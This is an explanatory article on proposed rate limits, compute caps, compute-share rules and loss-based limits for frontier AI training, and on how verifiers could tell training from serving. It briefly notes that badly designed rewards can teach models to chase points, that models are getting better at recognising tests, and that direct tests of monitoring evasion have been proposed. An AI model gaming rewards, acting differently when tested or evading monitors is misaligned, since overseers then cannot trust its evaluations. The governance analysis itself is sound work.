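# Rate limits on the compute and data fed into large AI training runs

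## How compute and data are fed into a training run

A rate limit on AI training caps how much computing, data or network traffic a company may use per unit of time while it trains a model. In a large training run, thousands of chips spend weeks or months passing an enormous body of text through the model, adjusting it slightly after each portion. A rate limit restricts the speed of this process, whereas existing law mainly addresses its total size. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, attaches extra duties to models trained with more than a certain total amount of computing. Most proposals for rate limits date from 2024 to 2026, and engineers have tried few of them, only at small scale.

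Any such limit involves a developer, whose computing it restricts, and a verifier, which checks that the developer complies. The verifier might be a regulator or a treaty body.

People who want these limits mostly want time. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, which Zvi Mowshowitz reprints in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026). The signatories think AI may soon automate AI research. They don't ask for a slowdown now, but they want tools that would give governments and industry the option of slowing down while security and oversight catch up. They say the obstacle is that no company or country wants to slow down alone. A verifiable limit would give each rival some confidence that the others are keeping to it.

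Competition is also the main reason companies give for refusing to go first. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, filed a stock-market prospectus in October 2026. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz interprets it to mean that the company will not slow down unless the whole industry does, and expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to automate its own research. Other objections concern power and privacy. Heim, Anderljung and colleagues, in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* (2024), think computing is a promising place to govern AI because large clusters of chips are hard to hide and easy to count, and a government can withhold chips from a buyer. But they warn that intrusive controls can leak private and commercial information and entrench the power of whoever decides who gets to compute. They add that better chips and algorithms keep reducing the computing needed for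 any given ability, so a fixed limit becomes less effective over time. This is a weaker objection to limits on the very largest runs, which only a few companies can afford.

### One training step

A language model consists of a great many adjustable numbers called parameters. It reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An English token averages about four characters, or four bytes. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026) divides a training step into four phases.

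The machines read a batch of text from storage and run it through the model, which predicts the next token at every position in the forward pass. The backward pass then works from the model's output back to its input and calculates how the error would change if each parameter moved a little. These values, one per parameter, make up the gradient. A chip can hold only a small part of a batch in memory, so it processes several portions in turn and adds up their gradients. An optimisation algorithm changes the parameters only after this is done, and the next step starts from the changed model. A batch usually holds between one million and ten million tokens. A batch for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, would hold about 26 copies of Dante's *Divine Comedy*, which is about 125,000 tokens long.

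No single chip could train a large model, so engineers split the work in several ways at once. With data parallelism, each group of machines keeps a copy of the model and processes a share of the batch. When a copy is too big for one group's memory, pipeline parallelism puts successive layers of the model on successive machines, which pass intermediate results forward and corrections back. Tensor parallelism splits the arithmetic inside a single layer. It requires so much communication that engineers normally confine it to the fast links inside a rack, a cabinet that often holds 72 chips.

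All copies of the model have to stay identical, so the groups exchange and combine their gradients before the parameters change, and each group has to wait for the last one to finish. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), an account of training on 504 GPUs (graphics processors, the usual chips for this work), notes that one slow machine stalls the entire job. A limit that slows one part of a run can therefore slow the whole run, at least until the developer removes that part.

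### The two networks

Gradients and training text travel over different networks. A data centre built for training has a backend network that links the racks and a slower frontend network that carries user requests, answers and model files. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta data centre with 83,000 GPUs, where each GPU gets 800 gigabits per second on the backend and 200 on the frontend. According to *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (2024), the backend in Meta's older research clusters likewise carries the gradient exchange, while the frontend handles control traffic. Layouts vary. The 504-GPU cluster, for example, has a dedicated storage network for reading in data and saving copies of the model.

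The separation between frontend and backend is convenient for a verifier because serving a finished model (running it to answer requests) needs the frontend, while a large training run relies on the backend throughout.

### Counting compute

Compute means computing work, measured in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second, so FLOP measures an amount and FLOP/s a speed, like kilometres and kilometres per hour. The abbreviations look alike and are easily confused. WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a law firm's summary of European rules, defines training compute as a cumulative number of operations "per second", which, read literally, would turn a threshold on the size of a run into one on its speed. *Today's largest data center can do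 more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) avoids this confusion by giving a data centre's speed as a number of runs of a known size per month.

A short formula gives the amount of compute in a run:

**training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens**

The estimate that training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token goes back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020). In the forward pass, each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition per token, for a total of 2 FLOP. The backward pass takes about twice as many, adding 4 more. The research institute Epoch AI uses the same reasoning in the guide to its estimation methods.

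The word "active" matters because many current models are mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of the model's parts. *ÜberWeb* (2026) lists Trinity Large with 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active for each token. The model trained on 17 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Using all 400 billion parameters would overstate the compute about thirtyfold.

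The formula fits pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from existing text. In reinforcement learning, which usually comes later, the model generates its own text and learns from scores given to that text. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) adds two forward passes to the formula for this phase, one to generate the text and one to evaluate it with a reference model. If both models are the same size, each token takes about 10 FLOP per parameter instead of 6, an increase that a limit written only in tokens would not reflect.

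Total compute can also be calculated from the hardware. In its guidelines on the AI Act, the European Commission (2025) accepts either the formula above or the product of four numbers: chips, seconds of use, peak FLOP/s per chip, and utilisation (the share of that peak the chips achieve in practice). It allows a 30% margin of error. Epoch AI estimates that utilisation in large runs is typically 30 to 50%, because chips spend much of their time waiting for memory or for each other.

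### A reference run

The example numbers used from here on come from an appendix to Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, which proposes limiting the traffic between racks. They are engineering estimates for a run that nobody has carried out, and the company generated the appendix with an AI research tool.

The model has 60 trillion parameters, about ten times Lucid Computing's guess for the largest current models. According to the appendix, each token takes 2.4 × 10^13 FLOP, which implies 4 trillion active parameters. Training on 40 trillion tokens of text therefore takes 9.6 × 10^26 FLOP, or roughly 10^27. The largest run in Epoch AI's published summary, which trained Grok 4, took about half that.

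For hardware, Lucid Computing assumes racks of 72 NVIDIA GB200 chips, each rack working at 2.88 × 10^17 FLOP/s. About 440 racks, or 32,000 GPUs, together reach 1.27 × 10^20 FLOP/s, and the duration follows by division:

**time = total compute / rate = 10^27 FLOP / (1.27 × 10^20 FLOP/s) ≈ 7.9 million seconds**

That is three months, or some 69 million GPU-hours.

On the same figures, text makes up very little of the traffic in a run. The cluster processes about 5.3 million tokens per second, so even a batch of ten million lasts only about two seconds. At four bytes per token, that is some 21 megabytes per second for the whole data centre, which a good home internet connection could carry. The gradient for one copy of the model, at one byte per parameter, is 60 terabytes, and the racks have to combine it at every step. One copy with everything needed to train it fills the fast memory of about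 36 racks, so the cluster holds around twelve copies. A verifier who wanted to limit the data would find it more practical to count tokens than to restrict the bandwidth for text, which would have to be extremely low to have any effect. Restricting the bandwidth for gradients does slow the run, because their volume is so large.

Three months is on the fast side because it assumes that each rack runs at 40% of 720 petaFLOP/s (a petaFLOP is 10^15 FLOP), the peak that NVIDIA lists for the rack's 8-bit arithmetic. SemiAnalysis, a firm that tests AI hardware, gives a peak of only 5 petaFLOP/s per chip, or 360 per rack, for dense arithmetic, in which the chip skips no zeros. *Generalized Tensor Parallelism* (Fan, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) reports a measured rate of 13.0 × 10^18 FLOP/s, or 1.06 petaFLOP/s per chip, for a 2-trillion-parameter model trained on 12,288 of NVIDIA's newer GB300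 chips. That is about a quarter of the 4 petaFLOP/s per chip assumed for the reference run, though the comparison is rough because the models and chips differ.

| Source of the rate | PetaFLOP/s per GPU | Time for 10^27 FLOP on 440 racks |
|---|---|---|
| Lucid Computing's assumption | 4.0 | 3 months |
| 40% of the dense peak from SemiAnalysis | 2.0 | 6 months |
| Rate measured by Fan and colleagues | 1.06 | 11 months |

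### Rate limit and total cap

The final model is the same in every row of that table, because it depends on the order of the training steps and what goes into them, not on how fast they run. A rate limit on its own therefore only delays the model. If a verifier halves the rate of the three-month run, the developer gets the same model after six months. A total cap of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would instead force the developer to train a smaller model or use less text, however long the run could last.

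In practice, a severe enough rate limit acts as a total cap, because no developer will wait forever. A rival that starts later can use better chips and methods, and may still finish first. Epoch AI estimates that longer training times have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, a trend that could end around 2027. If a limit made the reference run a hundred times slower, it would take 25 years, and nobody would start it.

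Developers can also respond to a mild limit by adding chips. If every rack runs at half speed, 880 racks will still finish the run in three months. Rule makers therefore have to specify whether a ceiling applies to a chip, a site or a whole company, and a ceiling per chip does little unless the number of chips is also limited.

### Three places to control the speed

The limits described so far apply to speed within a single run. They can act on the chips, the traffic between racks, or data admission, which means deciding which training data may enter and when. But a company's progress also depends on things other than its largest run.

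A rule could also target the share of a company's compute that goes to training. OpenAI split its compute about evenly in 2025 between serving users and research and development, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and in 2024 most of the research portion went to experiments rather than final training runs. Anthropic spent at most 27% of its compute budget on serving customers in the first half of 2026, by the calculation in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, and most of the rest went to training, research and the company's own use of its models. A cap on only the largest run would not limit experiments, and might free chips for them. A compute allocation rule, which sets the share that may or must go to a given use, would cover experiments too. It would also require more disclosure, because Anthropic, for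 example, treats its compute as one shared pool and does not publish how much goes to training, research and serving.

The last place to apply a limit is the interval between runs. A developer might train at full speed and then wait before starting the next model, much as Anthropic delayed training a model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. Suppose a company trains four models a year, one after another, each taking three months. Waiting three months after each run would cut that to two a year, as would halving the speed of every run. But with the wait, the first model arrives after three months instead of six, and safety researchers can study it before the next run starts. The company can use its chips to serve customers or run experiments during the wait, so a rule on intervals has to define what counts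 as the start of a new run.

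## Choosing what to limit

Whoever writes a limit has to choose a quantity to restrict, such as the compute used in a training run, and set a number for it. The choice of quantity matters as much as the number, because companies will tend to do more of whatever the rule doesn't restrict.

### Thresholds in current law

A developer that crosses one of the compute thresholds in current law takes on duties but can continue training. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks, test the model against attacks, report serious incidents and maintain its cybersecurity. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP and require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. None of the three laws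 sets a rate limit, and according to an overview in the Indian newspaper Business Standard, they place no limit on how quickly models can improve themselves.

A 2023 US executive order came closer to a rate limit. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, describes it as the first compute threshold in force anywhere. Companies had to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations and computing clusters with a capacity above 10^20 operations per second. The cluster threshold was a rate, but it measured the capacity of the hardware, and the reporting requirement did not limit how fast companies could train. President Trump revoked the order when he took office.

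In October 2026 a draft federal bill with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP was circulating in Congress. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that the investor David Sacks, who says Anthropic wrote the bill, objected that it would eventually cover startups far smaller than the leading companies. As he describes it, the bill also uses total compute to trigger duties.

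### A total cap joined to a rate limit

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, would turn such totals into prohibitions. In Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI* (2025), he proposes two hard limits:

- at most 10^27 FLOP of total compute behind any output of an AI model, including the model's training
- at most 10^20 FLOP/s while the model produces its outputs

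Companies would have to report models from a hundredth of each figure, 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP/s.

The rate limit applies to running a model, not to training it, so a developer could train at any speed as long as the total compute stayed below 10^27 FLOP. In the *Appendixes* to *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre defines the rate as the compute used to produce the next output divided by the time since the last one. For a model that serves requests steadily, this is roughly the speed of the cluster it runs on. Aguirre wants to prevent a runaway to superintelligence, and he worries about very fast systems even if their training stayed within the cap.

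The reference run, at 9.6 × 10^26 FLOP, would just fit under the cap, whether it took three months or three weeks. At 2 FLOP for each of its 4 trillion active parameters, the finished model needs 8 × 10^12 FLOP per token. The rate limit would therefore allow

**10^20 FLOP/s ÷ (8 × 10^12 FLOP per token) = 12.5 million tokens per second**

That is enough to send text to more than a million people at once, at ten tokens per second each. A company with more customers could presumably run several separate clusters, since Aguirre's limit applies to a system of connected networks, not to a whole company.

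Extending the same rate limit to training would change little. A run of 10^27 FLOP at 10^20 FLOP/s takes 10^7 seconds, or 116 days, compared with 91 days at the speed assumed for the reference run. Slowing training substantially would require a much lower limit. At 10^19 FLOP/s, the largest permitted run would take more than three years.

The main advantage of this proposal is that its limits are hard to misunderstand and affect only a few companies. Aguirre thinks a government could verify them with the cooperation of a handful of large firms, because few firms make advanced chips. But he concedes that as chips get faster, the rules will apply to smaller and smaller clusters, and eventually perhaps to single chips. He also expects objections over privacy and surveillance. He would have the US first ask companies to stop any run that might exceed the cap, then set up a national register of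 runs above 10^25 FLOP. Later, an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency could raise or lower the cap.

### How to count compute

A cap of 10^27 FLOP must specify which operations count. There is no agreed standard, according to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*. Estimates usually cover only the final pretraining run, leaving out earlier test runs and fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of material). Epoch AI includes the compute used to train any existing model that the developer built on, but records fine-tuning separately. The AI Act counts all compute intended to improve a model before release, including fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data (training text written by an AI model). SB 1047, a vetoed California bill, would have treated a large model as a new one after more than 3 × 10^25 operations of fine-tuning.

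Aguirre's count is the broadest. It includes every computation that could have affected the output, going back to the point where a human made a significant change. This matters most for distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on a larger one's answers. Suppose a company uses 10^25 FLOP to distil the reference model into a smaller one. The total is 10^25 FLOP if only that run counts, but at least 9.7 × 10^26 under Aguirre's rule, which also includes the training of the larger model.

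His rule also adds up compute across generations. If a company trains each new model on text from the one before, ten generations at 10^26 FLOP each would reach the cap, even though no single run came near it. The company might argue that its staff restarted the count by heavily editing the text between generations. The definition of a significant human change would probably become the most disputed part of the rule.

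These limits mostly leave out experiments. Aguirre doesn't count discarded trial models, and the usual estimates omit them too. A developer could therefore train many candidates and keep the best, and only that one would count toward the limit.

Number formats also complicate limits on compute. A typical AI chip does about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers. The formula for training compute gives the same total in either format, so a total cap treats the two alike, even though the 8-bit run needs only about half the chip-hours. The format matters more when a verifier works out compute from the hardware, because a developer that enters the chip's 16-bit peak speed for an 8-bit run will report about half the true figure.

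Aguirre's conversions illustrate the difficulty. He equates 10^18 FLOP/s with roughly 1,000 of NVIDIA's H100 chips or 100 of the newer B200. When both chips use the same number format, the B200 is only a little more than twice as fast. Most of the tenfold gap seems to come from comparing the H100's speed in a longer format with the B200's highest advertised speed.

A rule could deal with this by weighting each format. If an 8-bit multiplication were the standard operation, a 16-bit one might count as 1.2 operations and a 4-bit one as 0.7. The rule would also have to cover whole-number arithmetic, as SB 1047 did, and specify how to count a multiplication and addition that a chip performs together. Epoch AI counts the pair as two FLOP, and counting it as one would halve every total.

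### Why better algorithms weaken a fixed number

Barnett (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, treats more compute and more efficient algorithms as two routes to a more capable model. A cap closes only one of them, however carefully a verifier counts. Research cited in *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* suggests that better algorithms have been worth a doubling of compute every nine months, both for language models and for image recognition. If that pace continues, a fixed cap is worth more each year:

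**effective cap after t months = original cap × 2^(t/9)**

After three years, developers could do 16 times as much within the cap, and after five years about 100 times as much. A cap of 10^27 FLOP would then permit a model that takes 10^29 FLOP to train with today's methods. To hold the ability of permitted models steady, a regulator would have to halve the cap every nine months.

A rate limit loosens at the pace that algorithms improve, because a run that needs half the compute finishes in half the time. If a limit doubles the length of a run, nine months of algorithmic progress cancels the effect.

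In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). Outside estimates had been much higher. Some of the world's most capable models therefore fall below the threshold in SB 53 and used less than a tenth of the compute that Aguirre's cap would allow.

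McCandlish thinks a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs misses models that matter. According to *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, a Chinese news report from IT之家, that threshold left the rules not covering an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 since June 2026. McCandlish also expects algorithms to improve faster as AI takes over more of the research. Even at the old pace, lowering the threshold tenfold offsets only about two and a half years of algorithmic progress.

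These figures are a stronger argument against a permanent ban at a fixed number than against a threshold that triggers scrutiny. A regulator can examine a few harmless models without doing much damage, and can lower the threshold when it starts to miss dangerous ones. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recommends using compute as a first filter, along with a procedure for updating the threshold.

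### Limits that move

The number can also change on a schedule. An early proposal, inspired by the 2°C target in the Paris climate agreement, would let the largest training runs grow by 0.2 orders of magnitude per year. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. The ceiling in year Y is

**log10(maximum FLOP) = 24 + 0.2 × (Y − 2022)**

This allows growth of 58% a year, or tenfold over five years. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites research that found the compute used to train notable and frontier models grew by a factor of four to five each year between 2010 and May 2024. Five years at that pace would multiply compute by 1,000 to 3,100.

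The original schedule is already unworkable because it starts too low. Its ceiling for 2026 is 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a small fraction of the compute used to train Grok 4, and the reference run would not be legal until 2037. A ceiling so far below the compute used for existing models would also favour the companies that already have those models. A new schedule could start from the largest run to date, about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and reach 5 × 10^27 FLOP five years later.

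Better algorithms reduce the effect here too. If they multiply effective compute by 2.5 each year, a 58% annual increase in compute becomes fourfold growth in effective compute, about as fast as compute alone grew before.

If the limit on training compute rises more slowly than the supply of computing, unused capacity builds up, and anyone who breaks the agreement can suddenly train with much more compute. A limit that grows 58% a year rises somewhat faster than Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years. But companies have also been buying far more chips each year, so the supply of computing could still outgrow the limit.

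*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button", a global system to stop training above a critical amount of compute. Its possible thresholds for closer scrutiny include 10^25 FLOP for a run and 10^20 FLOP/s for the capacity of a cluster. A panel of experts would be responsible for revisions.

The two numbers are poorly matched. A cluster running at 10^20 FLOP/s would pass 10^25 FLOP in about 28 hours, but a developer willing to take three months could reach that total with a cluster nearly 80 times smaller. Aguirre's reporting thresholds are better matched, since a cluster running at 10^18 FLOP/s takes nearly four months to reach 10^25 FLOP.

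To choose a new threshold, the panel would look at broad tests of ability. If a model matched an earlier one using a quarter of the compute, the panel might cut the threshold to a quarter of its previous level. Al Ramiah and colleagues don't want the tests to trigger a pause, because nobody can test for dangers they haven't thought of. Compute would remain the trigger, and the tests would help the panel keep the threshold up to date. Which tests to use is still an open question. The threshold also needs to be updated quickly, and the European Commission can already change the AI Act's thresholds without full parliamentary approval.

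Their toolkit also includes FLOP caps built into hardware, and licences that chips need to keep working. Aguirre describes a metered version, in which each licence covers a certain amount of training, measured in time, FLOP or possibly tokens. If the authority issues licences on a fixed schedule, they become a rate limit. With an allowance of 10^25 FLOP a week, for example, the reference run would take 96 weeks. The authority could tighten or relax the limit by changing the size of the next licence. But the developer would depend on the authority every week, and Heim and colleagues worry about that kind of power over computing.

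### Shares of a company's compute

All of these limits require someone to define a training run or a model. A compute allocation rule avoids much of that work by dividing up everything a company computes. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, proposed such a rule in August 2026. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that a company should have to spend

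- at least 70% of its compute on serving outside customers
- at least 25% on safety research that it publishes

The remaining 5% could go to making models more capable, including training, experiments and the company's own use of AI in research. Raising the share for customers to 100% would amount to a pause, because the company would have to leave idle any chips that customers weren't using.

If a company with a million GPUs uses 27% of its compute to serve customers, the upper estimate for Anthropic in the first half of 2026, it has 730,000 GPUs for everything else. Under the proposed rule, it would use 700,000 to serve customers and 250,000 for published safety research, leaving 50,000. Its compute for developing more capable models would fall by as much as a factor of 15, depending on how much safety research it did before.

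Those 50,000 GPUs could still complete the reference run of 69 million GPU-hours in 58 days if the company used them for nothing else. A company with 100,000 GPUs would have only 5,000 left and would need 19 months. A rule on shares therefore heavily restricts experiments but may not stop the richest company from doing a very large run. That company could also buy more chips, but for each GPU it added to capabilities work, it would need enough customers to occupy 14 more.

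The rule lets companies keep earning money, which makes it easier to accept than a ban. Safety research is harder to police, since much of it also makes models more capable. AI Futures Project would have companies publish the results and most of the code, except details such as a model's architecture. A company that used its safety allocation to improve its products would then be paying for work that also benefits its rivals. But researchers who have to publish everything may avoid using the company's best methods, which would make the safety work less relevant. The group would therefore start at about 5% and adjust the disclosure rules until they worked before moving to 25%.

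In its own estimates, the group assumes that the safety research helps capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would. With that assumption, the cut in the example would be about sevenfold instead of fifteenfold.

Serving customers can also produce training data. An outside firm could use a company's model to generate data and sell it back, or the company could train on its customers' conversations. AI Futures Project would forbid companies to buy AI-generated data from outside or to train on customer data. Auditors inside the company would check that customers were real and that their data stayed out of training. Even under a full pause, engineers could keep making models cheaper to run, and a company might stockpile data beforehand.

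### Limits on measured ability

AI Futures Project would adjust the shares according to how capable models had become. OpenAI has proposed going further and making a measure of ability part of the limit itself. In November 2026 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it did not see in training. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports the logarithm of this number, also known as the loss:

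**log-perplexity = −average of ln(probability the model gave to each correct token)**

Lower scores are better. If the scores use natural logarithms, a model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would score 0.69. On OpenAI's main test set, drawn from its own code, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model that scored about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at scores between 0.70 and 0.68, but does not know what they will be.

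He wants developers to agree on a score that none of them will pass until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. For example, they might wait for a better way to check a model's written reasoning. He has not said what the first limit should be. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, support the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They would use perplexity alongside other evaluations. Progress past the first threshold would depend mainly on how well developers can monitor their models.

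Perplexity has the advantage of accounting for better pretraining algorithms. If a developer finds a way to reach the same loss with a tenth of the compute, a cap in FLOP becomes ten times looser, while a limit on loss remains just as strict. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* quotes an employee of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, who prefers perplexity to compute alone for this reason.

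But perplexity doesn't register what happens after pretraining. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki in December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published his own company's loss curve and welcomed shared measures, but he thinks loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. His strongest evidence uses OpenAI's models. Faisal gives their losses next to their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of ability:

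| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which is more capable. Large-scale reinforcement learning accounts for much of the difference. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. In Kaplan's view, a low loss guarantees a certain level of ability, but a higher loss does not rule out a more capable model.

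A limit on loss might also make models less safe. Kaplan fears that developers would pretrain smaller models and rely more on reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase points or pursue the wrong goals. In Anthropic's automated tests, larger pretrained models have shown less misaligned behaviour. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives scores falling from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for the larger Fable 5.2. These results only weakly support his argument because, as Kaplan points out, models have also become better at recognising a test. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) highlights another of Anthropic's concerns, that companies held at a limit could spend the time finding better ways to train.

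Comparing companies is also difficult because each uses its own test text and its own way of splitting text into tokens, and both affect the score. Microsoft's AI chief has made a similar objection, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. If developers agreed on a common test, they would have a reason to train for it. Pachocki acknowledges the problem of comparison and adds that nobody knows the lowest possible loss, since no model can predict text perfectly. Near that minimum, he expects small improvements in loss to bring large gains in intelligence. If he is right, limits set at equal intervals of loss would allow larger and larger jumps in intelligence.

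Kaplan would replace the single number with three measurements: a capability score taken after all training is complete, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Together they cover most of what perplexity misses, but they come later. A regulator can estimate a run's compute before it starts, while a developer learns the final capability score only once the model exists. A limit on that score can keep a company from using or releasing a model, but it can't reliably prevent the company from training one that exceeds the limit.

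AI Futures Project also considers limiting which models may do AI research, for instance by allowing only those that finished training at least nine months earlier. Its preferred long-term rule would limit risk directly. Independent assessors would estimate the chance that a company's work leads to an irreversible loss of human control, and the company would have to keep it below about 1% a month. The group derives this figure from an example with three leading companies, in which regulation reduces the total risk from 75% to 40%. It acknowledges that 1% is enormously high compared with the one in a billion per flight hour that US aviation rules allow for a catastrophic failure.

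A risk limit would reward a company for choosing a safer design, which no limit on compute does. But it would depend on the judgement of assessors, whom companies would lobby, and a hostile government could use it to punish a company it disliked. A limit in FLOP or in shares of compute is cruder, but it applies to every company in the same way, and outsiders can more easily tell when someone has broken it.

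## Telling a training run from steady serving

Most of the limits described so far don't restrict serving customers, and a compute allocation rule even requires it. To enforce these limits, a verifier has to tell from measurements whether a group of chips is training a model or running a finished one. Article VII of the draft treaty that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would let an international agency restrict the bandwidth between chips to separate permitted serving from prohibited training. If the agency still could not be sure which the chips were doing, their owners would have to switch them off.

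### How the two workloads differ

A training run ends once it has processed a planned amount of data. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (Mughees, Li et al., 2026) describes runs that keep thousands of chips at or near full power for days or months. Training Meta's Llama 3 405B, for example, used 16,000 H100 chips. Serving has no end date, and its load varies with user demand, with daily and weekly peaks. Duration alone is a weak test, though, because a popular service can also keep its chips busy for months.

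Synchronisation is a stronger sign of a training run. The machines in a training run wait for each other at every step, so their power use drops together. According to Mughees and colleagues, a facility can fall from nearly full power to an idle level of 20 to 25% within seconds and recover just as fast. The load on a serving cluster has no such synchronised pattern, because users' requests arrive at irregular times and nobody knows how much work an answer will take until the model has finished it.

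Training also needs much more memory than serving, six to ten times as much by Lucid Computing's estimate. Serving chips hold the model's parameters and some working data for each conversation. Training chips also need room for the gradient, the optimisation algorithm's running statistics on each parameter, and intermediate results for the backward pass. In Lucid's figures, each parameter takes one byte to serve and at least eight to train. A 72-GPU rack with 13.5 terabytes of fast memory can therefore serve a model of 6 trillion parameters with more than half of its memory to spare, but training the same model would take at least 48 terabytes, or four racks. A verifier can learn more from a rack's memory capacity than from how full the memory is. A group of chips that can't hold everything needed for training can't efficiently train the model on its own, but full memory is weak evidence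 of training because serving software can fill the spare room with more conversations.

Serving a model doesn't change it, so a serving rack can discard its working data when a conversation ends. Training changes the model's parameters at every step, and those parameters are the product, so developers save complete copies, called checkpoints, at intervals. *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer* (Foreman, 2026) explains that checkpoints and automatic restarts keep a crash from wasting the work.

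A training run can thus stop for an hour and lose little more than that hour, although a single broken machine is enough to stop it. In serving, a broken rack affects only the requests it was handling, but the customers who sent them notice immediately. Mughees and colleagues point out that operators generally can't postpone or interrupt a request without missing their response-time standards. If inspectors need to pause chips, they will cause less disruption in a training cluster than in one serving customers.

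### The gap in network traffic

Training and serving differ most in the traffic between groups of machines. Groups that train copies of a model exchange gradients at every step. During serving, the copies don't need to communicate with each other, so only requests and answers need to cross a group's boundary.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, estimate the gap for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, the gradient for one step is

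**671 × 10^9 parameters × 2 bytes ≈ 1.34 TB**

Each group sends this amount and receives as much again. If a step takes ten seconds, the total comes to about 2.7 × 10^11 bytes per second, which they round to 10^11. For serving, they assume 10,000 tokens per second per GPU and two bytes per token after compression. A group of 72 GPUs then needs

**72 GPUs × 10,000 tokens/s × 2 bytes ≈ 1.4 MB/s**

Training therefore takes roughly 100,000 times as much traffic as serving. At 1.4 MB/s, a group would need eleven days just to send the gradient for one step.

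The inputs are rough, but the gap remains large under much less favourable ones. SemiAnalysis lists a peak of 12,587 tokens per second per GPU for another large model, Kimi K2.5, on a 72-GPU rack, which would raise the serving figure to 1.8 MB/s. Lucid Computing assumes four bytes per token and triples the result for encryption and other overhead, which gives 5 to 6 MB/s of incoming text for a rack that serves a model several times the size of DeepSeek-R1. Even if serving takes 6 MB/s, and the training run uses one-byte gradients and takes a full minute per step, training still needs about 3,700 times as much bandwidth.

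The estimate depends on where the verifier draws the boundary. Serving a large model also involves heavy traffic, but only among the chips that share one copy of it. Sarbakysh and Moskvin note that one copy can occupy dozens or even a few hundred chips. SemiAnalysis' *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on DeepSeek R1 670B* compares a 72-GPU rack with separate eight-GPU machines, whose network links were 18 times slower than those inside the rack. At one response speed, the rack produced 4.4 times as many tokens per GPU. A verifier who drew a boundary around every eight-GPU machine would therefore see heavy traffic from honest serving, and restricting it would slow the service. The boundary has to enclose at least one whole copy of the permitted model.

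### An experiment on four GPUs

Sarbakysh and Moskvin also measured the gap on real hardware, at a very small scale. They used two machines in Microsoft's Azure cloud, each with two A100 GPUs, connected by 100-gigabit Ethernet. For the training workload, they continued training two existing models across both machines. One was Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, trained on web text for 400 steps, and the other was a small mixture-of-experts model. The software spread each model's parameters over the GPUs, so the machines had to exchange parameters in the forward pass and gradients in the backward pass.

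The serving tests used three finished models that produced text, images and short videos. A small program on each of the two machines counted the data passing between them.

| Work | Model | Traffic between the machines |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | about 1 to 3 GB/s |
| Training | Mixtral mixture of experts, 3.7 billion parameters | about 2 to 3 GB/s |
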